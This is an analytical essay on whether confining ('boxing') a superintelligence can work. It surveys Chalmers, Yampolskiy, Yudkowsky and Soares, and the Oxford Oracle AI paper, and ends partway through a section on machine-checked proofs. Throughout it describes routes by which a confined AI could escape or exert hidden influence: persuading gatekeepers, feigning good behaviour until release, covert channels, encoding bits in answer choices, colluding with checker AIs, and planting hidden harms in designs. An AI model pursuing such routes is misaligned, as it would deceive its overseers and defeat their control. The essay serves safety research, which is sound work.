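# Arguments that confining a superintelligence is futile

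## What confinement means and what is being called futile

Confinement, or boxing, means running an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. In the simplest setup, the program runs on a computer with no network connection, and a person reads its answers on a screen. Engineers already isolate untrusted software in similar ways. The debate in AI safety is about the much harder task of confining a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in almost every field. No such system exists, but since the early 1990s a number of writers have argued that confining one would fail, or that confinement strict enough to work would leave its owners with nothing they could use.

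These arguments depend a good deal on how far the system exceeds human ability. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, from AI++, his term for superintelligence, which exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His most pessimistic claims about confinement apply only to AI++, and he is fairly hopeful about confining systems at the lower levels.

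Discussions of boxing usually involve a gatekeeper, a person who talks to or watches the confined system and can release it. A confined system that only answers questions is an oracle. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the oracle has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text message. An escape is a hypothetical event in which a confined system gains unauthorised access to the outside world. Breakouts are real cases in which a model has reached systems outside the environment its operators intended. The models involved fall well short of superintelligence.

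Writers use "confinement" differently. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list boxing, containment and confinement as keywords for one subject. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system and "containment" more broadly, to include measures in the rest of the world such as enforcement.

The idea of confining a superintelligence, or "boxing" it, came before the arguments against it. In 1986 the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler suggested that people could confine machines of more than human ability and study their output safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early reply in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, ran role-play experiments in which he played the confined AI and tried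 to talk human gatekeepers into releasing him. Chalmers's paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy responded in the same journal with *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), which formally stated the problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classed boxing as a method of "capability control", which limits what a system can do, and distinguished such methods from those that shape its motives.

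### What a box has to keep in

The term "confinement" comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) retells his example. A customer gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that the program does its full job without leaking any of the data to its owner. But if the program also draws up the bill, it could hide some of the data in the exact amount, and the owner could recover it from a copy. To guarantee confinement, somebody would have to find and remove every possible channel, including the ones nobody thinks of as channels. Lampson suspected that such a guarantee might be routinely impossible for even moderately complicated systems. Where a channel had to stay, he advised reducing its capacity as far as possible while keeping the program useful.

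Yampolskiy extends this to intelligent programs, defining the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised the exchange. A legitimate channel is an output path the keepers intend, such as a text answer. Lampson's bill is also one, even when the program hides data in the amount. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication, such as the speed of a cooling fan. "Exchange" covers information going in as well as out, and Chalmers also wants to limit what a confined system can learn about its keepers. The word "authorised" matters more, because an answer that the keepers have read and approved seems not to breach confinement under this definition, whatever its later effects.

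*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines the same idea mathematically. Its "contained machine" is a deterministic Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that follows a fixed rule at every step. The way it computes its answers must not encode or entail a leak of classified information, and the answers themselves must not either. A machine that signalled classified information by varying the speed of its cooling fan would fail the first condition even if its answers leaked nothing.

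These definitions concern information, but others concern influence. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes boxing as, in essence, restricting a system's means of influencing the world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* requires only that confinement stop the AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead so large that nobody could oppose it afterwards. By that standard, a metal box that shields radio emissions is a confinement measure, but a stray signal that gave the system no such advantage would not count as a failure, though it would by Lampson's standard.

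Third, a box may have to keep in the system itself. For a present-day model this mostly means its weights, the numbers set in training that encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model elsewhere. The Oxford paper shows that the boundary is hard to draw, because a rule telling an oracle to stay in its box would have to cover the physical machine, any copy of its code, any slightly altered copy, other code that behaves similarly, and any set of subprograms that together do what the oracle does. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability. It lists copies of the system on the internet as a separate danger from tampering with the test environment and persuading operators to do dangerous things.

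Confinement can keep a system's weights and unauthorised messages inside and still fail to contain its influence. Suppose a laboratory keeps an oracle on an isolated machine and asks it to design a drug. The oracle returns a formula, the chemists approve it, and the drug turns out to do harm through a mechanism that none of them knew enough to spot. The weights never left the machine and no unauthorised message crossed the boundary, but the oracle still influenced the outside world through the one channel the laboratory had opened on purpose. The Conversation's *Rise of the machines*, a comment on Yampolskiy's 2012 proposal, argued that a confined AI could not do harm by direct action because it could only offer advice. That is true of direct action, but people can still cause harm by following the advice.

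### A box for testing and a box for use

Chalmers recommends confinement for testing. He would have developers create early AI and AI+ systems in virtual worlds and study their behaviour there before giving them access to our world. If the systems have undesirable properties, the developers can leave them in isolation and slow the simulation down. He hesitates to switch it off, because this would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. If the systems look helpful, the developers can remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems a connection to physical processes and access to their own code. Chalmers recommends these leaky boxes even though he considers a truly leakproof one "impossible, or at least pointless", a much-quoted verdict against confinement.

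*The AGI Containment Problem* is about the same kind of box. Careful developers will want to test an AGI before they use it, but testing a system of human-level ability or above may itself be unsafe, since many goals would give the system a reason to interfere. The developers need a container that works even when they do not know the system's abilities or goals.

Yampolskiy's 2012 proposal has a different aim, which is to keep the system confined permanently and have people benefit from it there. Live Science's *Humanity Must 'Jail' Dangerous AI to Avoid Doom, Expert Says* reported that he argued strongly for keeping AI "bottled up", and that he thought the safest form of contact was to let it pick among multiple-choice answers to specific scientific or technical problems. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out one political attraction of a permanent oracle. Libertarians,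 communists and religious groups would each want to give a free-acting AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

A test box has to hold only as long as the test lasts, possibly against a system of modest ability. But if the test wrongly finds the system safe, the keepers will release a dangerous system even though the box never leaked. A permanent box doesn't depend on such a test, but it has to hold through every question anyone ever asks the system, probably while the system or its successors grow more capable. An argument that no box lasts indefinitely is therefore a strong objection to confinement for Yampolskiy's purpose, but a much weaker one to confinement for Chalmers's.

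Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to be permanent. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, he claims only that the protocol "might delay" harm while humanity benefits. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he considers long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time to find a lasting solution. By September 2026 he had gone further. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared the control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine" that must never slip once, and called for a permanent ban on creating superintelligence. His position there concerns control in general, of which boxing is one part.

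### Four things "futile" can mean

A critic who calls boxing futile may mean that nobody could build a box that holds, that the box would be useless once built, that it would work only for a time, or that nobody is going to build it. These are separate claims, and a good reply to one can fail to answer the others. Chalmers's phrase "impossible, or at least pointless" combines the first two.

Most of the literature is about impossibility, a term that covers two claims of very different strength. The stronger is that a superintelligence would get out. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", and Chalmers writes of an AI++ that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". The argument from manipulation, which Yudkowsky's role-plays were meant to support, is also of this kind. The weaker claim is only that nobody can guarantee that the system will stay in. Lampson's suspicion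 about channels is a claim of this second kind, as are most later arguments from covert channels and from side channels, through which a computer unintentionally gives off information as it runs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the mathematical version, which is that limits inherent in computing make total containment impossible in principle. The weaker claim does not establish the stronger, because a box may hold even if nobody can guarantee that it will.

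Writers sometimes move from the claim that confinement is unlikely to work to the claim that it is impossible. Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports that earlier work found boxing unlikely to succeed, and concludes that powerful AI systems are "uncontainable", which doesn't follow from a low chance of success. The survey also repeats an older statement that researchers generally agree confinement is impossible to maintain. Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) had said only that this "seems to be" the consensus, based mainly on Vinge's essay, Chalmers's paper and Yudkowsky's experiments. That is a small sample, and one of these sources recommends boxing.

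The other half of Chalmers's phrase concerns uselessness. If a box let nothing out, its owners would gain nothing from it and could not even see what was happening inside. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* reaches a similar result by considering what the machine is allowed to know. If the machine is to be completely confined to a virtual world, all information about the real world counts as classified, so the machine cannot help with any real problem. This argument applies to perfect boxes and has much less force against a box that lets out a little, provided that what it lets out is useful and safe. Much of the dispute is about whether it can be both.

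The claim that a box works only temporarily is the mildest of the four, and many defenders of boxing would accept it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that indefinite confinement of an AGI is impossible, but adds that humans could still get limited benefit from a contained one with strong security in software, hardware and the handling of people. Chalmers thinks an initial period of safe observation is a reasonable hope for systems below AI++. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that a superintelligent oracle might talk or trick its way out, but denies that precautions are therefore a waste of effort, because a good physical box would at least close off the other routes. All three sources treat a temporary box as worthwhile. An argument that it is futile needs a further premise, such as that the time gained would be wasted.

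Some critics argue that confinement isn't useful at any level of capability, because weak systems don't need it and strong ones would escape. This argument succeeds only if there are no systems in between that would be dangerous if free but can't yet escape.

The remaining meaning is that developers may not use a box, however good it is. Chalmers observes that safety constraints may slow the path to advanced AI or reduce its impact, and that financial, intellectual or military competition may push developers to ignore them. He sets this practical problem aside and asks which constraints would help in principle. Neither a theorem nor better engineering answers the objection, since even a perfect box protects nobody if the people with the most capable systems decline to use it. The relevant evidence is how companies actually connect their models to the world and what they would lose by stopping.

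## The dilemma that a sealed box is useless and a useful box leaks

Chalmers's phrase "impossible, or at least pointless" comes from a few pages on what he calls the leakproof singularity. A singularity here is an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. In the leakproof version, the explosion happens inside a simulated world on a computer, and nothing gets out. Chalmers was more hopeful about this at first. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, he thought simulated evolution was the most plausible way to reach both AI+ and AI++, and also the safest, because people would build and monitor the simulated world where it took place. The system would be created inside the box rather than put there once it was finished.

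In the 2010 paper, Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early systems. Embodied machines might compete with people for space and energy, or physically hurt them, whereas a system in a virtual world can do as it likes there without acting directly on ours. The designers would write the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it could open a way out. Chalmers calls this rule "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that takes people out of their simulation. But he no longer believes that such a world could hold an AI++.

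### Chalmers's argument in steps

Chalmers doesn't number his premises, but his reasoning divides into these steps:

1. A confined system is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. The smallest such effect is that people observe it.
3. When people observe a virtual world, some information passes out of it.
4. So a box that is of any use is not leakproof.
5. The people who run the box have some means of giving the system more access to the outside world, and they decide whether to use it.
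6. What they decide depends partly on what they observe.
7. A superintelligence that knows enough about human psychology can work out which observations would lead them to release it, and can arrange for them to observe those things.
8. So if people observe a superintelligence that wants to get out, it will get out.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they establish very little. Suppose the keepers run a simulated world overnight and in the morning read only the size of its population. Some information has left, so the box is not leakproof, but the population is still inside and the keepers have no particular reason to let it out. The leak has given the keepers information without extending what the system can reach, as an escape would.

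Steps 5 to 7 have to bridge that gap. Step 5 is plausible because, as Chalmers notes, many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on giving it access to the internet or to physical machinery, so its makers have a reason not to seal it off completely. Step 7 is a claim about ability. Even an AI+ could tell its keepers about the diseases it would cure and the people it would save in the coming months if they let it. Chalmers thinks persuasion would be straightforward for an AI++, since it could reverse-engineer human psychology and use whatever worked. How well people resist persuasion is a separate, partly empirical question.

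The move from step 7 to step 8 also assumes, though Chalmers doesn't spell this out, that at least one thing the keepers could observe would lead them to open the box. Intelligence can help a system find such an observation only if one exists. If the keepers see only a daily population count, perhaps no number would persuade them. It's much harder to believe that nothing the system could say would persuade them over months of open conversation. So the strength of the argument depends on how much the keepers see and on what they have resolved to do about it.

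In a box for testing, this unstated premise is true by design. Chalmers's keepers plan to release the system in stages if it looks benign, so observing good behaviour will lead them to let it out. A system that wanted to leave could behave well until they released it, without having to find a weakness in anyone's psychology. The premise is much less secure for the permanent box that Yampolskiy wants, because those keepers have no plan to release anything and may have removed the means of doing so. Replying to commentators in 2012, Chalmers said he wasn't sure that people should never release a system they had reason to think benign, because somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ eventually and it is better if the first one is benign. That seems a fair point, but it commits him to keeping a way to release the system, and his argument depends on there being one.

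The conclusion also depends on the system wanting to leave. Chalmers assumes that advanced systems have goals and preferences, though he calls this a working assumption and admits that it may be a sort of anthropomorphism. A superintelligence with no interest in the outside world would be safe even in a leaky box. But its keepers would have to know that it had no such interest before they relied on that, which is what the test was meant to establish.

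### Information that leaks in

Step 7 requires a system that knows something about people, and a system can learn this without talking to anyone. Chalmers gives the example of an AI++ with access to human texts. It could easily model much of our psychology from them and then, under observation, behave in ways that would make us let it out. He therefore adds a second condition to the leakproof ideal, that keepers must also stop information from leaking in. They must not communicate with the system or give it information about us.

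Chalmers thinks nobody can fully meet this severe condition. People design the virtual world, so a sufficiently clever inhabitant can draw conclusions about them from the design. The designers should minimize quirks and remove any hint that the world is designed, but an AI++ might find hints they overlooked. He jokes that an "unintelligent design" movement might arise inside the simulation, looking for evidence of design that reveals the designers' weaknesses. Even without hints, an AI++ might devise exit strategies in case somebody had made its world.

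One way of building the virtual world shows how hard such hints are to avoid. Simulating something like our physics in full, brains included, would take enormous computing power. Chalmers suggests giving the world a simple physics and running its inhabitants' minds as separate processes, much as video games do. This takes less computing power and makes it harder for the systems to find and enhance their own machinery. But inhabitants who examined their bodies would presumably find no brains. Chalmers expects them to become Cartesian dualists, who hold that mind and body are distinct substances. A superintelligence might instead correctly conclude that something outside its world was running its mind, which is the fact its keepers want to hide.

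The second condition, that the system know nothing about our world, also makes it less useful. Such a system can't cure our diseases, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* made the same argument about a fully confined machine. Chalmers's keepers accept this loss because they only want to study the system.

A world cut off from ours may also be too bare to produce a superintelligence. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, a sceptic in the symposium on Chalmers's paper, held, as Chalmers reports his view, that intelligence is not just information-processing and depends crucially on embodiment. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values would slow any intelligence explosion, because values need a rich environmental context. If he is right, a world bare enough to hide us from its inhabitants might also limit their intelligence so much that they would not be dangerous.

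Chalmers replied that developers can build in whatever embodiment and culture intelligence requires. They could put the AI in a robotic body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing. He was defending the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and the reply works well enough for that, but it creates a difficulty for the box. If the developers base the simulated culture on human life, they put inside the box much of what they were supposed to keep out. They could instead let the simulated inhabitants develop their own culture over many generations, but that would be slow and expensive, and the developers would have little control over the result.

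### How much a superintelligence could infer from very little

An obvious reply to Chalmers is that he credits a superintelligence with knowledge it has no way of getting. Any system, however clever, needs data, and a few quirks in the design of a simulated world provide little data about human beings.

The best-known answer is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which is meant to show a boxed AI's situation from the inside. In it, the people of Earth, who have an average IQ of 140, see stars brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte, which form a single picture. A second picture comes ten years later, and then a third. By then physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and they understand much of the physics of how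 the objects move. They conclude that their universe is a simulation and that the senders are rather stupid, and over a very long time they get out. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently, and claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky grants that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, so *n* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. Twenty bits are enough for about a million, and a single picture in the story has four million bits, so this limit still allows a great deal to be inferred. He also grants that a redundant message carries no more information than a compressed version of it, and that a bit is no evidence about a quantity it has zero correlation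 with across the worlds one thinks probable.

The last of these concessions matters most for the keepers of a virtual world, who can choose its laws. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), a computational physicist writing as titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, argues at length that nobody could derive general relativity from them, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Einstein's nor Newton's theory of gravity, so a mind that studied such pictures perfectly would learn the rules of a graphics program.

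The essay also argues that a webcam could never pick out the attraction between two real apples. Half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. Two apples filmed falling side by side move towards the ground at the same rate and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the viewer has to suppose that a body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture is out of shot. More frames soon stop helping, because frame 2,001 adds almost no information to the first 2,000. Physicists found the laws of nature by isolating one variable at a time with equipment built for the purpose, and titotal argues that no amount of intelligence can replace those experiments.

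I think it's fair to say that titotal wins on physics.

But to get out of Chalmers's box, a system needs to know what would persuade the people watching it, not how our physics works. The laws of a simulated world may be uncorrelated with ours, but they still reflect the people who chose them. Designers pick laws that take little computing power to simulate and set problems that interest them. An inhabitant might infer from this that it has makers and that their computing power is limited. That is far from knowing what would persuade a particular person, and nobody has shown that the evidence would be enough to work that out. Chalmers's "almost certainly" therefore looks too strong for a bare world with no human input and few observations.

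His fallback strategy needs hardly any inference, because it relies only on the possibility that the system has designers. A system that suspects it is being watched could behave in ways that most observers would approve of. This could work if its keepers plan to release a well-behaved system, but would fail if they do not plan to release any system.

Yudkowsky's story is also weaker evidence than it first appears that a mind could escape using scant data. By the time his simulated people get out, the aliens have begun teaching them words, shown them how to signal back and given them internet access, and the people have read the aliens' physics papers. They also have half a billion years to plan in what is three days for the aliens. Chalmers notes that a mind in a virtual world can't think faster than the machine running it allows, and its keepers can slow the simulation down. The story does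 illustrate how keepers who underestimate a system may widen a narrow channel themselves. titotal concedes that any real AGI would have far more data than the one in his essay, and a system that has learned from human text has plenty of data about people.

### The bunker and Alice

A later version of the dilemma doesn't rely on psychology. It appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares recall that sceptics used to assure them that nobody would be foolish enough to let an advanced AI act freely. The two would reply that an AI's makers could easily stop it from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. Such an AI would be "safe but useless", since it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything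 either.

Now suppose the makers let the AI talk to one person, Alice, and hope to get miraculous new technology through her. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand as she orders the parts, follows the instructions and switches on the result. The AI can then act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is true even if Alice is loyal, sceptical and impossible to persuade, because her job is to carry out the AI's plan. They say people often mistake this for a claim that the AI would have to manipulate a paranoid gatekeeper, which they think a sufficiently smart AI probably could do.

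In Chalmers's version, the danger comes when the keepers release the system, so he has to assume that they can release it, that it wants to leave, and that it understands what would persuade them. The Alice version requires none of these assumptions, because the system can stay in its box forever and still influence the world through the answers its owners asked for. Training gatekeepers to resist persuasion doesn't help, and neither does making release impossible. Keeping the AI ignorant of human psychology doesn't help much either, because it can do harm through the design of a machine or molecule without knowing anything about the person who builds it.

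The argument relies on three premises in place of Chalmers's. The first is that the owners want results beyond human ability. The second is that they act on those results without being able to tell whether the results do only what the AI claims. The third is that the AI's aims conflict with theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second by saying we would have about as much luck verifying a superintelligence's invention as verifying a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick us. The third explains why they think alignment (giving an AI the aims its makers intend) could work in principle, whereas getting good outcomes from an unaligned AI in a box could not.

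All three premises are plausible for an unaligned superintelligence asked to invent new technology, but less so for smaller requests. People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, and then Alice understands enough of what she is doing to refuse. A large part of the dispute over restricting and checking answers is about how many valuable questions are of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the AI can use any channel through which it can affect the world to do things we don't like. That is probably true, but some channels may not be wide enough for a catastrophe. If an AI may only recommend chess moves, about the worst it can do with the moves alone is lose a game on purpose.

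Chalmers's argument has a similar gap, because information can leave the box without the system leaving. In the Alice version, the gap is that some unwanted influence may not be enough to do great harm. Yudkowsky and Soares close the gap by assuming that the owners want something enormous from the AI, since a channel wide enough to revolutionise engineering is also wide enough for a disaster. They have good evidence that developers do want this, but owners who wanted less could use a narrower channel.

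### How much a useful box has to let out

Both versions of the dilemma sound strongest when leaking is treated as all or nothing, so that any box with a screen counts as leaking, whether the screen shows one digit or a library. Engineers who deal with leaks usually ask how much gets through and how fast. Yampolskiy's protocol likewise aims only to make the box more secure. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also compares designs by relative safety. Its abstract warns that people could fall for an oracle's traps or become dependent on it, but maintains that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs.

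Chalmers sometimes treats leakage as a matter of degree. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that we are probably simulated beings ourselves, and that our creators would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably go unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might leave millions of them running overnight and collect statistics at the end. These would pose little danger to the scientists, he argued, because the greatest risk of leakage comes from observed simulations. But collecting statistics is also a way of observing, and it lets some information out. If Chalmers is right that the danger is small, a box can leak a little and be useful to science while still confining what is inside. However, the keepers in his example are superintelligent and may be better at building such boxes than we are.

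A test can be worthwhile even if it yields very little information. Identifying the best of a thousand candidate designs takes about ten bits. But people who receive only those ten bits have to trust the process that produced them. To learn why one design won, they have to examine the systems' behavior and perhaps their reasoning, which exposes them to far more than ten bits.

For AI and AI+, Chalmers accepts this kind of imperfect box. He calls the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal but says that approximating it can still be useful. He hopes for an initial period of safe observation, which depends on developers avoiding red pills and not communicating with the systems. The method isn't foolproof, but he considers it almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies. Running a virtual world strains the computer, but this drawback also helps a little, because it limits how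 far the systems inside can improve themselves and gives their keepers time to examine them.

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an online essay on aligning brain-like AI, develops the test-only box in much more detail. It proposes "simboxes", simulated worlds in which artificial agents grow up without learning that they are in a simulation. The first worlds would have the technology of a fantasy novel or an early period of history. Information would generally flow only outwards. Human judges would watch the agents, with access to their thoughts and memories, and score how far each one acts for the good of others. In the final test, an agent that has gained supreme power must choose between keeping it, to everyone else's detriment, and giving up its own life to bring the others back.

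The simbox lets out a great deal of information, and its security rests almost entirely on Chalmers's second condition, that nothing about us leaks in. The proposal also addresses his worry that agents might act on the mere possibility that they have designers. The designers would write religions and philosophies for the simulated world in which no god rewards or punishes anyone for altruism, so the agents would have no reason to behave well for an audience. This would be a weak defence against an AI++, which could presumably come up with the idea of such a god by itself. But the essay's agents are meant to be roughly human in ability, or slightly beyond in some respects, and Chalmers thought the prospects were better in that range.

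A simbox also avoids the Alice problem while the test is running, because nobody asks the agents to invent anything. The developers learn which designs produce altruistic agents. To benefit from that knowledge they still have to build something, and the essay's cost estimate includes one final training run outside the box. The agent from that run will know about computers, human beings and probably simboxes. Even if the agents in the test were trustworthy, they knew about none of these things, and the box can't test whether the same design stays trustworthy when its agents do.

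## Whether restricting or checking the answers makes a box both safe and useful

Chalmers's dilemma leaves room for a box that lets out a little information. The people running it could limit how much an oracle tells them, or accept only the answers they can check. Either way, they give up most of what a superintelligence could offer and hope that the rest is both safe and useful.

### Counting yes and no answers

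One precaution in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is to allow the oracle only three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". An oracle limited in this way needs much longer to persuade anyone and has less room for a hidden message. Each answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. A probability given to three significant figures has roughly a thousand possible values and carries about ten bits, though keepers who get fuller answers may need fewer follow-up questions.

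The bits add up over a series of questions. Twenty yes/no answers can form 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 different sequences, so an oracle that foresaw how its keepers would react to each sequence could choose among that many courses of action for them. A page of English has about 3,000 characters. At roughly one bit per character, a common estimate that allows for redundancy in the language, a page carries about 3,000 bits, enough to select among 2<sup>3000</sup> possibilities. Keepers who asked one yes/no question a day would need more than eight years to receive that much information.

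The keepers' choice of questions limits a boxed superintelligence's control, even when its answers select among a million courses of action. If the keepers use twenty yes-or-no questions to pick one compound from a list of 1,048,576, the result will be a compound from their own list. That is safe only if every compound on the list is acceptable. Experts could examine two options one by one, but for a million they need some general reason to think that nothing on the list is dangerous.

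Yampolskiy's 2012 protocol applies the same idea to single questions. He calls a question safe if a person could find the answer without help from a superintelligence, and he would have a group of experts review each question before it is asked. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the oracle which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, and if it is wrong, people still get the cure three years later.

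Yampolskiy compares such an oracle to a very lucky guesser, but a hostile oracle would be a very unlucky one. Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who chooses by coin toss finds it in either three or six years, or four and a half on average. An honest oracle that knows the answer cuts this to three years and a hostile one raises it to six, so asking saves or loses an average of a year and a half compared with guessing. Even the worst outcome, six years, is one the scientist already risked by guessing.

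This arrangement is safe because it offers so little. People have to invent both cures themselves, so the oracle only saves them time. Few important questions seem to have two answers that human experts already consider equally likely and equally harmless. Keepers who have saved three years with one bit will also be tempted to ask for a second bit, and then for an explanation.

Short answers don't remove the oracle's long-term influence either. The Oxford paper warns that an oracle's answers could still push human development in certain directions. One of the paper's remedies is to reset the oracle after each run, so that it can't carry a long-term plan from one question to the next. This should help, but the keepers' later questions will reflect the earlier answers, and a superintelligence might infer from a question what an earlier copy of itself had been trying to do.

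### Counting what a checker accepts

Checking lets the keepers accept longer answers, because they throw away the ones that fail. A simple measure of the system's remaining freedom is log<sub>2</sub> *N*, where *N* is the number of different outputs the checker would accept. If only one output can pass, the system has zero bits of freedom. A refusal to answer also counts as an output if the keepers allow it.

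For a yes/no question whose answer nobody can check, *N* is 2 and the system has one bit. If the keepers can test the answer, only the true one passes and *N* falls to 1. Checking helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. The prime factors of a very large number may take longer to find than anyone can wait, but an ordinary computer can multiply them in an instant. Only one set of primes gives the right product, so an oracle asked for the factors can only answer correctly or stay silent.

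A mathematical proof leaves the oracle far more freedom, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. Ten lemmas (small results used to prove a larger one) that don't depend on each other can appear in 3,628,800 different orders. The oracle can encode almost 22 bits in its choice of order, more than twenty yes/no answers can carry. But every order proves the same theorem, and the keepers could run the checker inside the box and let out only its verdict. The oracle would then control only one bit, by choosing whether to supply a proof. It can't use that bit to convince the keepers of a falsehood, but they also don't learn why the theorem is true.

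Checking limits the oracle much less when the answer is a drug design. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10<sup>60</sup> molecules of a suitable size, which gives an oracle about 199 bits of choice. Suppose the keepers' tests reject all but one molecule in a trillion. That removes only 40 bits, and the oracle can still choose among 10<sup>48</sup> molecules. Some of these may do harm that the tests don't cover. The Oxford paper calls such hidden harms in otherwise brilliant technology "poison pills".

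A one-page business plan contains about 3,000 bits of information. If a company's directors would reject all but one page in a billion, their check removes about 30 bits and leaves 2,970. They also judge the plan partly by whether it convinces them, so a clever author can influence the check. And they can't observe the plan's effects, which depend on customers, competitors and governments, until they have carried it out.

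Log<sub>2</sub> *N* measures how much choice the system has, which doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Ordering ten lemmas involves many possible choices but hardly matters, while a single bit could be disastrous if it answers whether to open the box. The keepers most need to know whether any output that passes would do serious harm. If the system is honest but fallible, it may be enough that such outputs are rare. A hostile superintelligence would look for one on purpose, so their rarity gives much less protection.

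The same difficulty limits random checks. The Oxford paper suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then testing a random sample after the oracle has answered. If a thousand tested answers are all right, the keepers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in a thousand are wrong, however many questions they have asked. But among a million answers, almost 3,000 could still be false. If the oracle lied only once in the million, a sample of a thousand would have one chance in a thousand of including the lie. Random checks are therefore useful for measuring how often an oracle makes careless mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch one that lies only on the answer that matters most.

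### Yudkowsky's case against checking

Yudkowsky argues that checking fails for the outputs people would most want to use. He makes the case in items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. A system smarter than people in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't go through all the possibilities themselves. Its outputs also take effect in a world that people only partly understand. A plan for something people can't already do must rely on at least one fact they didn't know, so they can't work out everything else the plan will do.

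He concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it begins, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field. The claim is about pivotal acts, his term for tasks large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thinks people could not check and then safely use any AI output that would accomplish such an act.

The argument assumes that people who cannot find a plan also cannot check it, but in some fields they can. The factors of a large number, for example, can be hard to find but are easy to check by multiplying them. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a more general case, a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that makes the answer clear to any competent person who examines it, even one who doesn't trust the genie. (NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions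 a computer can check quickly, even if finding them is hard.) A box that let out only such answers would protect people from simple lies and could still teach them things they could not have discovered themselves.

But showing that a plan achieves its goal doesn't show that it has no other effects. A trial can show that a drug shrinks tumours without showing what the drug does twenty years later. A factorisation has no further effects to look for, because it only matters whether the factors multiply to the right number. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where side effects matter and people have no complete list of them.

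The keepers might have other AIs check the answers. The Oxford paper proposes asking several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate without exchanging messages, by reasoning about each other's code. A system that designs a machine might commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves the design. This requires systems that can verify each other's commitments, which he says human-level intelligences couldn't do. The proposal remains reasonable for weaker oracles.

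Yudkowsky also allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person in a very simple domain such as noughts and crosses. Mathematics is complex, but people know all the rules a formal proof must follow, so it is a good test of how much checking can achieve.

### Machine-checked mathematics as a test

A formal proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The proof must be written in an exact language, such as the widely used Lean. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a hostile author gains nothing by being persuasive or far more intelligent than the reader. It would have to find a fault in the checker to get a false theorem accepted.

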